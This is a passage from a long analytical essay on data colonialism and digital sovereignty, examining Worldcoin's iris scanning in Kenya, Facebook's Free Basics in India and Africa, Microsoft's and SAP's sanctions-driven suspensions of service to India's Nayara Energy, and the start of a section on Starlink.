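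The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also relies heavily on consent. Couldry and Mejias credit it with challenging the assumption that companies may collect whatever they like, but they doubt that consent protects people adequately. Companies profit by combining records, and a person who agrees to each collection separately can't foresee what the combination will reveal. An identity check, a payment record and a phone's location may each seem harmless, but together they can show which clinic someone visits. Cohen has proposed a rule, semantic discontinuity, that would limit combining separate datasets. Kenyan regulations go a little way towards this by requiring separate consent for each use, which Aburili found Worldcoin had failed to obtain.

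The court ordered the destruction of "personal biometric data" but didn't mention software. Tools for Humanity had told the commissioner that the first phase of its plan was a "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase". If it used the Kenyan scans to train its recognition software, deleting the images doesn't undo any resulting improvement to the software. *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* (Kagonye, 2026) quotes the commissioner's notice, which also refers only to biometric data. Couldry and Mejias's theory helps to explain this gap because it is concerned with who kept the value of the data, while a privacy lawyer would ask whether anyone can still identify the people in the pictures.

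Techweez (2026), a Nairobi technology site, argued that months of debate about privacy and consent had missed the main issue, which was that the scans were raw material for a worldwide identity system Kenya wouldn't own. Ownership by itself may not matter much. Kenya doesn't own the standards behind email, and few people mind, because no company can use them to shut Kenyans out. Ownership would have mattered if banks or government offices had come to require World ID, because its owner could then have changed the terms or refused someone an identity.

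In Emerson's terms, Kenyans hardly depended on Worldcoin. When the government stopped the scanning, people lost a chance to earn 7,000 shillings, but no hospital or school had to close. The company probably needed Kenya more than Kenya needed it, since a quarter of its users were there. The case is perhaps most useful for showing that a country can suffer a good deal of appropriation with almost no dependence. It also suggests that the easiest time to set conditions for a new identity system is before anyone relies on it.

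Couldry and Mejias suggest that data protection law may help data colonialism to last. They borrow from the economic historian Karl Polanyi the idea that new economic arrangements first disrupt a society and then provoke rules that make them bearable. Aburili's order fits this pattern. It barred the company from scanning Kenyans without an adequate risk assessment or with consent bought with its cryptocurrency, and so set out how it could return lawfully. Whether this is a flaw depends on what is wrong with the scanning. A company can put right deception and pressure by removing them, but if the wrong was turning human bodies into a source of profit, better forms only hide it. Couldry and Mejias lean towards the second view, but they don't explain why an adult who understands the bargain shouldn't be free to make it.

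Economics and law offer a rival explanation of Worldcoin's behaviour. In the peer-reviewed study *Regulatory entrepreneurship's threat to digital sovereignty*, Mutung'u, Martin and Brewczyńska (2026) call it regulatory entrepreneurship, in which a company enters where the law is unclear, grows fast and lobbies for rules that suit it. They find that Worldcoin complied minimally with data protection rules, used the tokens to expand and lobbied the executive, but that political and legal resistance eventually closed the project. A company doesn't have to be a coloniser to try this strategy, since taxi apps have used much the same one in rich cities.

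The strategy doesn't work equally well everywhere, though, and older colonial divisions do seem relevant here. Worldcoin also scanned eyes in London, and regulators in Spain, Portugal, France and Argentina looked into it, which fits the theory's claim about rich countries. But it didn't offer its tokens to people in the United States. According to Techweez (2023), the company attributed its different approach there to regulatory uncertainty, and Kenyan legislators asked whether it had exploited their weaker laws. Legal uncertainty apparently didn't deter the company in Kenya. Kwet's version, in which poorer countries remain on the losing side, explains this difference more directly than a theory in which anyone can be colonised.

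### Is "colonialism" the right word?

The most obvious objection to the term "data colonialism" is that colonialism killed people. The communication scholars María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord made this objection in 2019 in the peer-reviewed journal *Television & New Media*. They argued that data companies' methods aren't colonialist because they don't involve brutal physical violence, and that "data extractivism" is the correct description. The AI researcher Kate Crawford has worried that talk of data colonialism might obscure parts of actual colonialism.

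Couldry and Mejias accept the difference but deny that it invalidates the comparison. They say that colonial powers also ruled through law, science and record-keeping, and that violence gave way to these methods as colonial societies developed, while a few people remained convinced that the world's resources were theirs to take. In their view, the comparison draws attention to the history of colonialism rather than obscuring it.

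This reply is only partly convincing. Colonial law and science worked because soldiers backed them, whereas Tools for Humanity had no soldiers and lost in court. The definition by function is also too broad. English landowners who enclosed common fields also took a resource, used the law to make it seem normal and helped to feed a new economy, but few historians would say that they colonised the villagers. Besides, an Orb scan does not deprive a Kenyan of her eyes in the way that seizing land deprives a farmer of it.

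She has still lost something, though "loss of control" describes it better than "dispossession". She can't change her irises as she could a stolen password, so a company that keeps the scan has a lasting way to recognise her. Kenyan organisations have mostly spoken of extraction. Nora Mbagathi, who directs the Katiba Institute, said after the deletion that people are treated as "an extractable data source" all over the world, "but especially in Africa". *Worldcoin in Kenya*, by ICJ Kenya, another of the groups that went to court, reports the argument that short-term rewards for data could pave the way for "a type of digital colonialism".

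A related objection concerns race. Colonisers used race to decide whose land they could take and whom they could enslave, so a theory that counts white Londoners among the colonised may lose sight of what made colonialism distinctive. The sociologist Tressie Cottom uses the idea of racial capitalism, rather than colonialism, to explain how platforms draw in and exploit racialised groups. Couldry and Mejias answer that racial capitalism has colonial origins. They cite Gargi Bhattacharyya, who argues, following the historian Patrick Wolfe, that colonisers set out to get rich and used racism to justify dispossession. Couldry and Mejias conclude that a history of colonialism already includes race, and can include class and gender. Their account of where racism's economic uses came from is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a profile of a London shopper and a scan of a poor Kenyan belong to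 the same system, which the critics doubt.

Antonio Casilli, who studies digital labour, objected in 2017 that crude talk of colonialism treats formerly colonised countries as mere victims of outside power. The Kenyan case supports his objection, since local groups brought the lawsuit and a Kenyan judge decided it.

Slobodian's objections come from the history of empire, and his point about local intermediaries fits Kenya well. Compradors were merchants and officials who made their living between a colony and foreign traders. He thinks the literature on data colonialism treats them as a passing phase of conquest, when empires depended on them throughout. Platinum De Plus found people for Worldcoin to scan. Worldcoin also had Kenyan lawyers and, for a while, a registration certificate from the Kenyan state. A campaign aimed only at San Francisco would have missed all of them. But his point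 corrects the colonial comparison more than it refutes it, because relying on local partners did not make empires any less colonial.

Slobodian raises a more troublesome objection to Couldry and Mejias, who call convenience a myth. He replies that people get real enjoyment and free time from their devices, and may not want anyone to liberate them. The Kenyans who queued for hours plainly wanted the money, but that doesn't prove the exchange was fair, since people also accept bad wages when they need work. Neither side can easily say what a fair price would have been, because 50 dollars was generous if World ID failed and the scans were useless, but very little if it became the world's identity system.

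Slobodian suggests that users in rich countries resemble creoles, people of mixed standing who are exploited but also benefit, because their pensions rise with technology shares. Worldcoin's tokens extend this argument to Kenyan users, by giving each of them an asset whose price would rise if the project did well. Facebook has never done this for its users. The stake was very small and gave Kenyans no say in how the company treated their scans, but a simple division between owners and the colonised still doesn't describe them very well.

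Slobodian's most important criticism is that critics of digital empire rarely call for stronger national control, even though the end of empire usually produced nation-states. He gives two reasons for this. One is that China has shown that a state can build its own internet and use it to stifle dissent. The other is that many of the critics follow the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who argued that colonial hierarchies of race and knowledge outlived independence, so that national control of a data centre may only enrich a new elite. Couldry and Mejias therefore say that resistance must be framed globally, even when people carry it out locally. Slobodian would rather have governments coordinate to protect their autonomy, as they tried to do in the 1970s, and cites Brazil's legal action against Elon Musk's social network X.

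The Kenyan case gives some support to each side. Worldcoin stopped because an independent state had a regulator, a parliament and courts that could order it to. No global movement stopped it. Yet the same state had rolled out its own identity scheme, Huduma Namba, without the risk assessment that the Data Protection Act requires. The Katiba Institute also challenged that scheme in court, and won in 2021. The ability to sue whoever was collecting their data, whether a foreign company or their own government, therefore protected Kenyans more than national ownership did. Māori organisations have tried another approach, in which a community controls its own data.

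A court order is much less useful against a company that the country can't do without. allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Kassait, who left office in November 2026 after six years, called talks with multinational technology companies "lopsided". If a country relies on other people's clouds, she asked, "what conversation can you possibly have?" Legal reforms that would help the regulator pursue cases across borders were unfinished when she left. They would make it easier to punish another company like Worldcoin, but Kenya would still have nowhere else to keep its records if a cloud company threatened to leave.

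## Facebook's Free Basics in India and Africa

Free Basics was a Facebook service that let people open selected websites on their phones without paying for data. Unlike Worldcoin, which reached Kenyans with its own devices and a few local agents, it depended on local phone companies in every country, so national regulators could easily stop it. India's regulator did so in 2016, but the service spread through much of Africa with little opposition.

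### How the service worked

Zero-rating means that a mobile operator does not charge customers for certain data. *Access granted* (Nothias, 2020) traces Free Basics back to 2010, when 50 operators began to zero-rate a text-only version of Facebook. In 2013 Facebook started Internet.org, a partnership with other companies to bring more people online. Its app launched in Zambia in July 2014 with 13 free services, including Facebook, Wikipedia, a job portal and a women's rights site. Facebook renamed the app Free Basics in 2015.

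Websites paid nothing to join Free Basics, and mobile operators paid for the data. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told operators at a 2014 industry conference that people who tried a few free services would soon want the rest of the internet and pay for it. His interviewer called the service a "gateway drug". Facebook stood to gain users in countries where most people were not yet online.

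A user needed a SIM card from a participating operator. When she opened a health site, her request went to a Facebook proxy server, which fetched the page and sent it to her. The operator didn't charge for this traffic. BetaNews' *Facebook launches Internet.org Platform and opens up to more developers* quotes the original rules, which banned video, internet calls, file transfers and high-resolution photos. Sites also had to work without JavaScript, the code that makes many web pages interactive, and without the usual encryption, though Facebook later allowed encryption.

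Facebook therefore decided which sites could reach people who had no money for data. In *Leveraging Facebook's Free Basics Engine for Web Service Deployment in Developing Regions*, Singh, Nanda and colleagues tested how it used this power by submitting their own sites. Facebook's developer FAQ, *Free Basics*, listed a wait of eight to ten weeks, but the company approved their textbook site in two days and their news site in two weeks. Facebook's staff asked only for technical changes, and the researchers concluded that the company was a "neutral" gatekeeper.

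Neutral rules can still exclude a lot. The researchers had to convert their textbooks from PDFs into images, and a third site, on which South Africans reported potholes and power cuts, couldn't use maps or detect users' locations. Some visitors to the news site used its suggestion form to ask for Google and YouTube. The limits had a sensible purpose, since operators probably wouldn't have given away unlimited video. But Facebook wrote them and had already built versions of Facebook and Messenger that complied, which a rival whose main product was video could not do.

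Facebook also controlled the order in which people saw the sites. The home page showed two or three under each topic and put the rest in a long alphabetical list. Singh and colleagues suspect that their textbook site, Learn Basics, had fewer visitors than Bugle News partly because it came later in the alphabet. Because all traffic passed through the proxy, Facebook could record what everyone did on the service, including people who weren't logged in to Facebook. Couldry and Mejias would count this as data colonialism.

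### India's refusal

In 2013 only about 15% of Indians were online, which left roughly a billion people for Facebook to reach. Zuckerberg met Prime Minister Narendra Modi in October 2014, and a few months later Internet.org announced that its app would launch in six Indian states.

The activist group Save the Internet objected that this violated net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally and not charge more for some of it. They complained that Facebook didn't explain how it chose the sites, and that its choices favoured Western companies over Indian start-ups. They also thought the name Internet.org would make newcomers believe they were getting the whole internet from a charity. Sixty-seven digital rights organisations from around the world signed an open letter against the service.

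Facebook made some concessions. In May 2015, it opened the service to any site that met its guidelines (Facebook, *Announcing the Internet.org Platform*, 2015), and it changed the service's name before the national launch. Neither concession affected the difference in price, so a start-up outside the service still had to compete with free sites inside it.

On 9 December 2015 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India asked the public whether operators should be allowed to charge different prices for different sites. Facebook responded with a huge advertising campaign and prompted its Indian users to send the regulator a pre-written email in support of "Free Basics and digital equality for India". The campaign may have backfired. Critics took its cost as proof that Facebook wasn't acting out of charity, and the regulator noted that most individual comments, on either side, didn't answer its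 questions.

On 8 February 2016, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India announced the *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016*, which barred operators from pricing data according to its content, with exceptions for emergencies and for closed networks that don't use the internet. The regulator reasoned that an operator shouldn't set prices this way because it relies on many other networks to carry its customers' data. It also argued that price differences would favour large companies, which could bargain better with operators. Telling customers about a plan's limits wouldn't protect them, it said, because people can't judge the internet until they have used it.

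Most Indians weren't online yet, and the regulator was mainly concerned that the free selection of sites would shape these newcomers' "knowledge and outlook". It also doubted that people who were offline because they were poor would later be able to pay for the full internet.

This doubt also supports the other side. If a woman still can't afford data after a month of Free Basics, the ban takes away the only part of the internet she had. The regulator's answer was to let operators give away a limited amount of data for use on any site. That would be better for her than Free Basics, but the regulator didn't require any operator to offer it.

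The United States and the European Union judged schemes like Free Basics case by case, while Chile and the Netherlands banned them. India chose a ban partly because case-by-case rulings favour companies that can afford long legal disputes. The maximum fine was only 50,000 rupees a day, up to a total of 5 million, but the regulator could also order an operator to withdraw a tariff, so it didn't need authority over Facebook. Facebook soon confirmed to the trade publication afaqs! that Free Basics was no longer available in India (*Facebook shuts down Free Basics in India*).

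Marc Andreessen, a member of Facebook's board, tweeted after the ban that anti-colonialism had been "economically catastrophic" for India for decades. The tweet caused outrage, and critics of digital colonialism have cited Free Basics ever since.

### Why African countries did not follow

Of the stories about Free Basics that Nothias found in some 1,500 English-language news sources, 62% were mainly about India. Many observers assumed that the Indian ban had ended the programme. Nothias checked by using a VPN, which can make a computer appear to be in another country, to open the Free Basics website from almost every country in Africa. Where Free Basics was available, the page showed this and named the operator.

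One researcher found that Free Basics was live in 28 African countries in July 2019 and that 32 had offered it at some point. Facebook listed 30 because it left out Botswana and still included Congo, Morocco and Chad, where the service had closed. The researcher's method can't measure how many people used Free Basics, and Facebook wouldn't disclose the number.

Nothias attributes the lack of opposition partly to a change in Facebook's approach. Facebook stopped advertising the programme heavily and worked more with local organisations. Through the Praekelt Foundation, a South African non-profit, it helped 100 organisations, including fact-checkers, investigative journalists and charities, adapt their sites for Free Basics. Groups like these might otherwise have joined a campaign against the programme.

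African digital rights activists also had more urgent problems than Free Basics. Between 2014 and 2016, internet restrictions accompanied about a third of elections in sub-Saharan Africa. In 2016, Ugandan entrepreneur Sherifah Tumusiime had planned to write a blog post about the dangers of Free Basics, but when her government blocked social media and mobile money on election day, she wrote about that instead.

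Some experts opposed a ban because it would have raised costs for the poorest customers where data was expensive and many people already used zero-rated offers. The think tank Research ICT Africa's *Much ado about nothing* (2016) generally defended zero-rating as a gateway for new users and a way for smaller operators to compete. Facebook's main African partner, Airtel, usually wasn't the largest operator in its markets.

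The size of India's market helps explain why Facebook fought so hard there, and the campaign against Free Basics had allies in India's many software companies, which had something to lose. But almost any government that licenses phone companies could have blocked Free Basics, whatever the size of its country. Egypt did, reportedly because Facebook wouldn't let the government spy on users.

India was unusual in having both activists who pressed for Free Basics to be refused on users' behalf and a regulator that would listen. The activists were mostly middle-class programmers, journalists and lawyers who knew how to run an online campaign, and their case for Indian start-ups matched the Modi government's enthusiasm for the technology industry. The regulator published the comments it received, held a public meeting and ruled against the wishes of Facebook and most of the phone industry. Indian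 operators' licences already provided for customers to have unrestricted access to lawful content, whereas no African country had net neutrality rules when Nothias did his study.

### Was some access better than none?

In spring 2017, researchers from Global Voices, an international network of writers and activists, tested Free Basics in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines. Each used the app in their home country and judged it against agreed benchmarks. Their report, *Can Facebook Connect the Next Billion?* (2017), found that no version met local language needs, and that the versions for Pakistan and the Philippines each offered only one local language. The researchers found many American and British corporate services but little local content, no email service, and a lack of public service sites and independent news. The app also repeatedly prompted them to log in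 to Facebook.

Facebook replied that the Global Voices study contained inaccuracies and that a few testers couldn't represent millions of users (Nieman Lab, *What hath Facebook wrought?*, 2017). Singh and colleagues provide better evidence in Facebook's defence. They paid people in 15 countries to run an app that copied the full list of services, and found that about 80% of the services appeared in only one or two countries. The few available in all 15 included AccuWeather and BBC News. In most countries with a local-language list, that list was at least as long as the English one. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Singh and colleagues counted sites, while Global Voices judged whether they were useful.

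Global Voices accepted that some internet is better than none, "but not on Facebook's terms", because it thought most of the limits on Free Basics were artificial. The disagreement is largely about what to compare Free Basics with. Free advice on pregnancy is plainly better than none, but a small amount of free data for any site would probably be better still. In a survey by the Alliance for Affordable Internet, 82% of mobile internet users said they would prefer full access with a limit on time or data. But someone has to pay for that access, and operators had agreed to pay for Free Basics only because they expected it to bring them customers.

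It is hard to establish whether Free Basics led people to pay for data. Facebook's *One Year In* (2015) claimed that more than half of the people who came online through the service were paying for data within 30 days. The company's advertisements in India put the figure at over 40%, and The Wire's *Exploring the dubious maths behind Facebook's Free Basics* questioned whether Facebook could tell who was new to the internet. Neither figure shows how many people would have bought data anyway.

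The Alliance for Affordable Internet's *Is zero rating really bringing people online* reports a survey of 8,000 mobile internet users in eight countries, conducted in late 2015 and early 2016. Only about 10% had ever used a zero-rated service, so the findings about those users rest on roughly 800 people. Nearly nine in ten of them had been online before they first used one. By the time of the survey, 28% had moved entirely to paid plans, 35% used both free and paid services, and 37% used only free ones, including public Wi-Fi. Although 63% were paying for some access, many may have been paying before they tried the free service. The survey didn't collect data on income, so it can't show whether zero-rating helped the poorest users most.

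These results suggest that people used zero-rating more as a stopgap when they ran out of credit than as an introduction to the internet. Staff at several operators told BuzzFeed much the same about Free Basics, according to ICANNWiki, and in Panama the operator Digicel sent customers to the service automatically when their data ran out. The service is still useful to people who can't afford more data until payday.

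The most striking evidence of a benefit comes from elections. *Connecting the Unconnected* (Hatte, Loper and Taylor, 2025) covers 8,814 parliamentary races in 17 African countries and uses differences in when Free Basics arrived to estimate its effect. The service significantly increased the election of women, but only after one electoral cycle and only where elections were fair. The effect was larger where the press was less free. Slides by Loper suggest that operators launched the service earlier in larger and better-connected markets, which makes its effect harder to separate from that of growing internet use.

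The researchers attribute the effect to the diverse and progressive content people saw through their Facebook connections. If they are right, India's regulator was correct that a free selection of services can change how people think, though many people would welcome this change. The influence can also be harmful. Myanmar got Free Basics in 2016 and, as Nothias notes, also suffered violence driven by social media, though he doesn't show that Free Basics caused it.

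### What remains in 2026

Free Basics still exists, but nobody has published a reliable recent count of the countries where it is available. Human Rights Research Center's *The Cost of Meta's Free Basics* (2026) puts the number at more than 55, the same figure that Facebook, now Meta, gave in 2020. It also recounts a 2022 Wall Street Journal report that a software fault had led operators to charge people for supposedly free services, and that the charges had reached about $7.8 million a month.

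Meta has since changed the model. *Facebook introduces Discover* (Zeevi, 2020) describes an app that gives people a daily allowance of free data for any website, excluding video and audio, and treats all sites equally. This addresses the complaint that Facebook chose the sites, but the traffic still passes through Facebook's proxy. Discover would probably still break the Indian rule, which forbids charging different prices for data based on the type of content.

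The other successors favour Meta's own products. In Bangladesh, the operator Robi switches customers who run out of data to a limited free version of Instagram (Telecompaper, *Robi launches Instagram Basic Mode for users with no data balance*). The South African operator Telkom is extending free access from Facebook to Instagram (Mogotlane, 2026, *Instagram joins SA's zero-rated revolution*). In Nepal, the operator Ncell has offered both Discover and a free version of Facebook since July 2024. Customers with no credit can see Facebook with pictures, but the rest of the web only as text (Dinesh, 2025, *Ncell launches Facebook basic mode and Discover*).

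## Microsoft's suspension of service to Nayara Energy

India could refuse Free Basics because the phone companies that delivered it needed Indian licences, but making a foreign company continue a service is harder. In July 2025 Microsoft, an American company applying European law, suspended the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy's access to its email, messaging and stored data.

Nayara's refinery at Vadinar, in the western state of Gujarat, can process 400,000 barrels of crude oil a day. According to S&P Global (2025), Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, and 72% of the crude that reached Vadinar in the first seven months of 2025 was Russian. The Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara. Kesani Enterprises, a consortium owned by a Russian investment firm and a subsidiary of the Mareterra Group, owns another 49.13% (The Week, *Microsoft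 suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). Rosneft denies controlling Nayara.

### Eight days without Outlook

On 18 July 2025 the European Union adopted its 18th package of sanctions against Russia over the war in Ukraine. *EU Targets Russia's Energy, Financial and Defense Sectors in 18th Sanctions Package* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, explains that asset freezes on 14 people and 41 organisations took effect the next day. Nayara was one of those organisations. The EU cited Rosneft's stake in the company, the Russian crude and the Russian government's oil revenue.

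Nayara's staff lost access to Outlook email and Teams messaging on Tuesday 22 July, according to Reuters' sources cited in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara said Microsoft had cut it off from its own data without notice, even though its licences were fully paid. The company turned to Rediff, an email provider in Mumbai. Nayara's staff could then email each other again, but Rediff couldn't retrieve their old messages and files from Microsoft's cloud.

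Nayara found a substitute for its email service within days, but not for its archive. Much of the difficulty of leaving Microsoft came from the archive, and a recent copy kept outside Microsoft's cloud would have made leaving considerably easier.

Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court (*Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd*, 2025). Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav heard Nayara's lawyers on 28 July, but nobody appeared for Microsoft. He notified Microsoft of the case and set a hearing for 30 July, but didn't order it to restore any services. Microsoft restored them before that hearing. Nayara's lawyers still wanted the main case to go ahead, but Kaurav declined to keep it pending. His order of 30 July allowed Nayara to file again if necessary and left both sides' legal arguments open. A further order on 6 August let Nayara send Microsoft any remaining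 grievances, which Microsoft was to address.

Nayara got its email back, but Kaurav never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend it. Nayara nevertheless announced that the court had disposed of the petition "in favour of Nayara Energy", and WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) repeated this in its headline.

### How European law reached an Indian customer

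The EU regulation behind the asset freezes bars anyone it covers from making "economic resources" available to a listed company, directly or indirectly. These include intangible assets that the company could use to obtain money, goods or services. A cautious lawyer could read that definition as covering a software subscription, though an email account isn't an obvious example.

The regulation applies to companies incorporated in the EU wherever they operate, and to other companies for any business they do at least partly in the EU. Microsoft's American parent company therefore doesn't have to follow it everywhere. But Microsoft also has European subsidiaries and data centres, and if it used any of them to serve Nayara, the regulation may have applied to that work.

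Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted "without any legal requirement to do so under US or Indian law" (WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension*, 2025). This appears to be correct, but EU law may still have required the suspension. Microsoft didn't respond to WorldECR's request for comment. After restoring the services, it said that it was committed to supporting all its customers in India and worldwide, and that it was "engaged in ongoing discussions with the European Union towards service continuity" (Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*). The discussions suggest that Microsoft thought EU law might apply.

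A company that is unsure whether sanctions apply has good reason to suspend service before finding out, because breaking sanctions can be a crime, while a wrongly suspended customer can usually only sue. Governments that impose sanctions can therefore influence companies well beyond the cases their law clearly covers. An Indian business that relies on Microsoft depends to some extent on decisions by the European Union, where it has no vote and may do no business, as well as on decisions by Microsoft and the US government.

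The case for the sanctions is fairly strong. The EU wanted to reduce Russia's income after it invaded Ukraine, and Nayara contributed to that income by getting most of its crude from Russia. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The EU's 18th Sanctions Package Against Russia*, read the listing as a sign that the EU was willing to pressure companies outside its borders. The Indian government said that it doesn't subscribe to unilateral sanctions. But even someone who supports these sanctions might worry about the method, because a government with a worse reason could use it just as effectively.

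This case is a poor example of a foreign owner controlling a captive nation. Russians owned much of Nayara, the EU made the law, and an American company applied it. Nobody was trying to dominate India. Still, people abroad, over whom Indian voters had no influence, decided whether an important Indian company could read its own email.

### Lost software and lost ships

The sanctions themselves caused most of the physical disruption at Vadinar. At least two tankers failed to collect fuel and one cargo of crude went elsewhere, according to the Pakistani magazine Profit. Shipowners asked to end their contracts, and the refinery reduced operations because it lacked ships and had too little fuel storage. These problems would have arisen even if Microsoft had done nothing, and restoring Outlook did not end the shipping shortage.

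The harm from losing Microsoft's services is harder to judge. Nayara's lawyers told the court on 28 July that the company was "immensely prejudiced". After the restoration, Nayara said there had been "no disruption to business continuity". The company needed to show urgency in court and reassure customers afterwards, so neither statement is very reliable. Employees must have lost a lot of working time during eight days without old emails and shared files, but the refinery's lower output was not attributed to the software in reports from that week.

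Nayara had a longer dispute with SAP, the German company whose software handles Nayara's accounts, supply chain, plant maintenance and staff records. SAP's Indian subsidiary suspended support on 24 July 2025. In its petition, quoted in Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP*, Nayara called the software its "central nervous system" and said it couldn't switch to an alternative after 18 years of customisation. Nayara had an incentive to exaggerate, but replacing a system like this would be much harder than replacing email.

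SAP withdrew updates, expert help and the keys needed to modify the software. Nayara ran its own installed copy and complained mostly about the growing risk of failures and security holes. The most urgent problem came when India changed its sales tax on 22 September. Nayara's lawyer said Nayara couldn't issue invoices without a new module, which SAP had blocked. SAP's lawyer replied that SAP hadn't released an update for the new tax to any company (Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*).

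The two disputes illustrate Kwet's distinction between having a copy of a program and using one on its owner's computers. Nayara lost its cloud email at once, but its installed software became riskier over months, which gave the company time to go to court. A deadline such as the tax change could leave much less time.

### What the courts could and couldn't do

Nayara brought its case against Microsoft under section 9 of India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, according to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. Section 9 lets a court grant temporary protection while private arbitrators settle the dispute, so even a full hearing on 30 July would probably not have decided whether European sanctions can excuse a company from an Indian contract.

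The lawsuit probably hastened the restoration, which came within two days of Kaurav's order. But Microsoft was also talking to the EU, and it had many other Indian customers who might have wondered whether they would lose service too. In Emerson's terms, Microsoft's need for the Indian market gave India some power over it. The available evidence can't show which of these pressures mattered most.

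Nayara's lawsuit against SAP involved the same sanctions and the same court, but SAP didn't back down. In *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr* (Bansal, 2025), the judge who heard the first application in September refused urgent relief. SAP's lawyers had shown him a clause in the support agreement that made the software subject to EU export laws. They also relied on a part of the EU regulation that requires European companies to make their "best efforts" to stop foreign subsidiaries from undermining sanctions. One of them said SAP's officials would end up in a German jail if they restored the services. The "best efforts" duty falls on European parent companies, and Microsoft's parent is American, which may be why Microsoft could give way so much sooner.

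Nayara won an interim order on 21 September 2026, almost 14 months after SAP's suspension. Justice Vikas Mahajan told SAP India to resume support immediately and refused to delay his order by a few weeks. According to Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026), he found on a first view of the evidence that SAP had broken a contract that gave Indian law priority over conflicting foreign rules. He also treated SAP India as separate from its German parent and said that restoring support would cause the Indian company "no inconvenience".

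This last point is doubtful, because SAP's lawyers had told the court in 2025 that the Indian company couldn't provide the support without its German parent. If that is right, an order against the subsidiary works only if people in Germany cooperate, and a judge in Delhi can't protect them from German prosecutors. Mahajan's ruling is also provisional, so neither lawsuit has produced a final decision on whether the sanctions justified a suspension.

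Nayara was also an unusually strong plaintiff. It could afford some of India's leading advocates, and Mahajan stressed the company's importance to the country's energy supply during an oil crisis. A small exporter in the same position couldn't make that argument and might not survive a year of litigation.

### What changed in India and The Hague

Indian courts and tribunals have since dealt with similar disputes, which the lawyers Mehrotra, Agrawal and Goel (2026) describe in *Sanctions 2026*. Early in 2026 the National Company Law Tribunal heard claims by an Indian chemicals trader under US sanctions. The Indian affiliates of American companies had withheld payments to the trader because they feared the US government would penalise their parent companies. The tribunal rejected this excuse, mainly because both sides were Indian and had traded entirely within India, in rupees and under Indian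 law.

In June 2026, however, the Gauhati High Court accepted a bank's refusal to process payments for goods that had travelled on sanctioned Iranian ships. It agreed that foreign sanctions aren't themselves Indian law, but the contracts required compliance with them, and the customer's incorrect disclosures had also broken Indian rules. Foreign software companies can therefore protect themselves by writing sanctions into their contracts more clearly. A large Indian customer might be able to refuse such a clause, but most customers accept a cloud provider's standard terms.

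The Indian government has also moved towards domestic software, though the Nayara case doesn't seem to be the main reason. The Hindu reported in October 2025 that the email accounts of about 1.2 million central government employees had moved to a platform run by the Indian company Zoho. Zoho had won the contract in 2023, two years before Microsoft suspended service to Nayara.

The International Criminal Court made a more direct change after its own dispute with Microsoft. In February 2025 the US government sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had switched to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft denied that it had ceased or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official without making clear who had disconnected him. The denial does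 not contradict the report, because it covered services to the court as a whole rather than Khan's account.

Khan's case was legally simpler than Nayara's, because Microsoft has to obey American sanctions. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. The change should protect the court from another American order. The court will now depend on Germany instead, but this is probably safer, because Germany is a member of the court and the United States isn't.

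## Starlink and the discretion of one owner

Three people told Reuters that Elon Musk ordered engineers to cut off Starlink satellite internet during a Ukrainian offensive in September 2022. Starlink belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. No law required the reported order, whereas Microsoft suspended Nayara's email because of a European law.

### Internet from low orbit

Most older communications satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, matching the Earth's rotation so that they appear still from the ground. One of them can cover about a third of the planet, but the distance causes a delay. A user's request travels up to the satellite and down to a ground station, and the reply makes the same journey back. Those four crossings total 144,000 kilometres and take a radio signal almost half a second. Starlink's satellites fly at roughly 500 kilometres, so the four crossings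 take about a hundredth of a second, which is fast enough for a video call or for steering a drone.

A satellite this low passes out of a user's view within minutes, so her terminal, an antenna about the size of a pizza box, has to keep switching to the next one. The satellites can also relay her signal to each other until it reaches a ground station, perhaps in another country. A remote village therefore needs only electricity, a terminal and a clear view of the sky, while a phone company might have to lay a hundred kilometres of cable to reach a few dozen customers there. Satellite internet has less of an advantage in cities, because everyone in an area shares the capacity of the few satellites overhead, and one cable can serve a whole street.

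Starlink had 13.6 million subscribers at the end of September 2026, according to Keith's (2026) *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%*. That was 1.6 million more than three months earlier, and the network had grown to 11,100 satellites, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*. SpaceX said in the prospectus for its 2026 share sale that it served 164 countries, territories and other markets in March.

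Starlink accounts for roughly two-thirds of all active satellites, according to Space Daily's *On 19 August 2026, SpaceX pushed its Starlink constellation past 11,000 satellites* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports a higher figure of about 75% from the prospectus, but that figure covers only satellites that can manoeuvre. Starlink's share of the world's internet users is tiny by comparison. Most people who depend on it heavily are where cables and phone masts are missing or broken, for example in a war.

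Rivals are slow to appear partly because a company can't start with a small network for one country, such as Nigeria. A satellite in low orbit spends most of its time over oceans and other countries, so the company has to launch hundreds of them before anyone gets continuous service. Adding another country after that costs relatively little.

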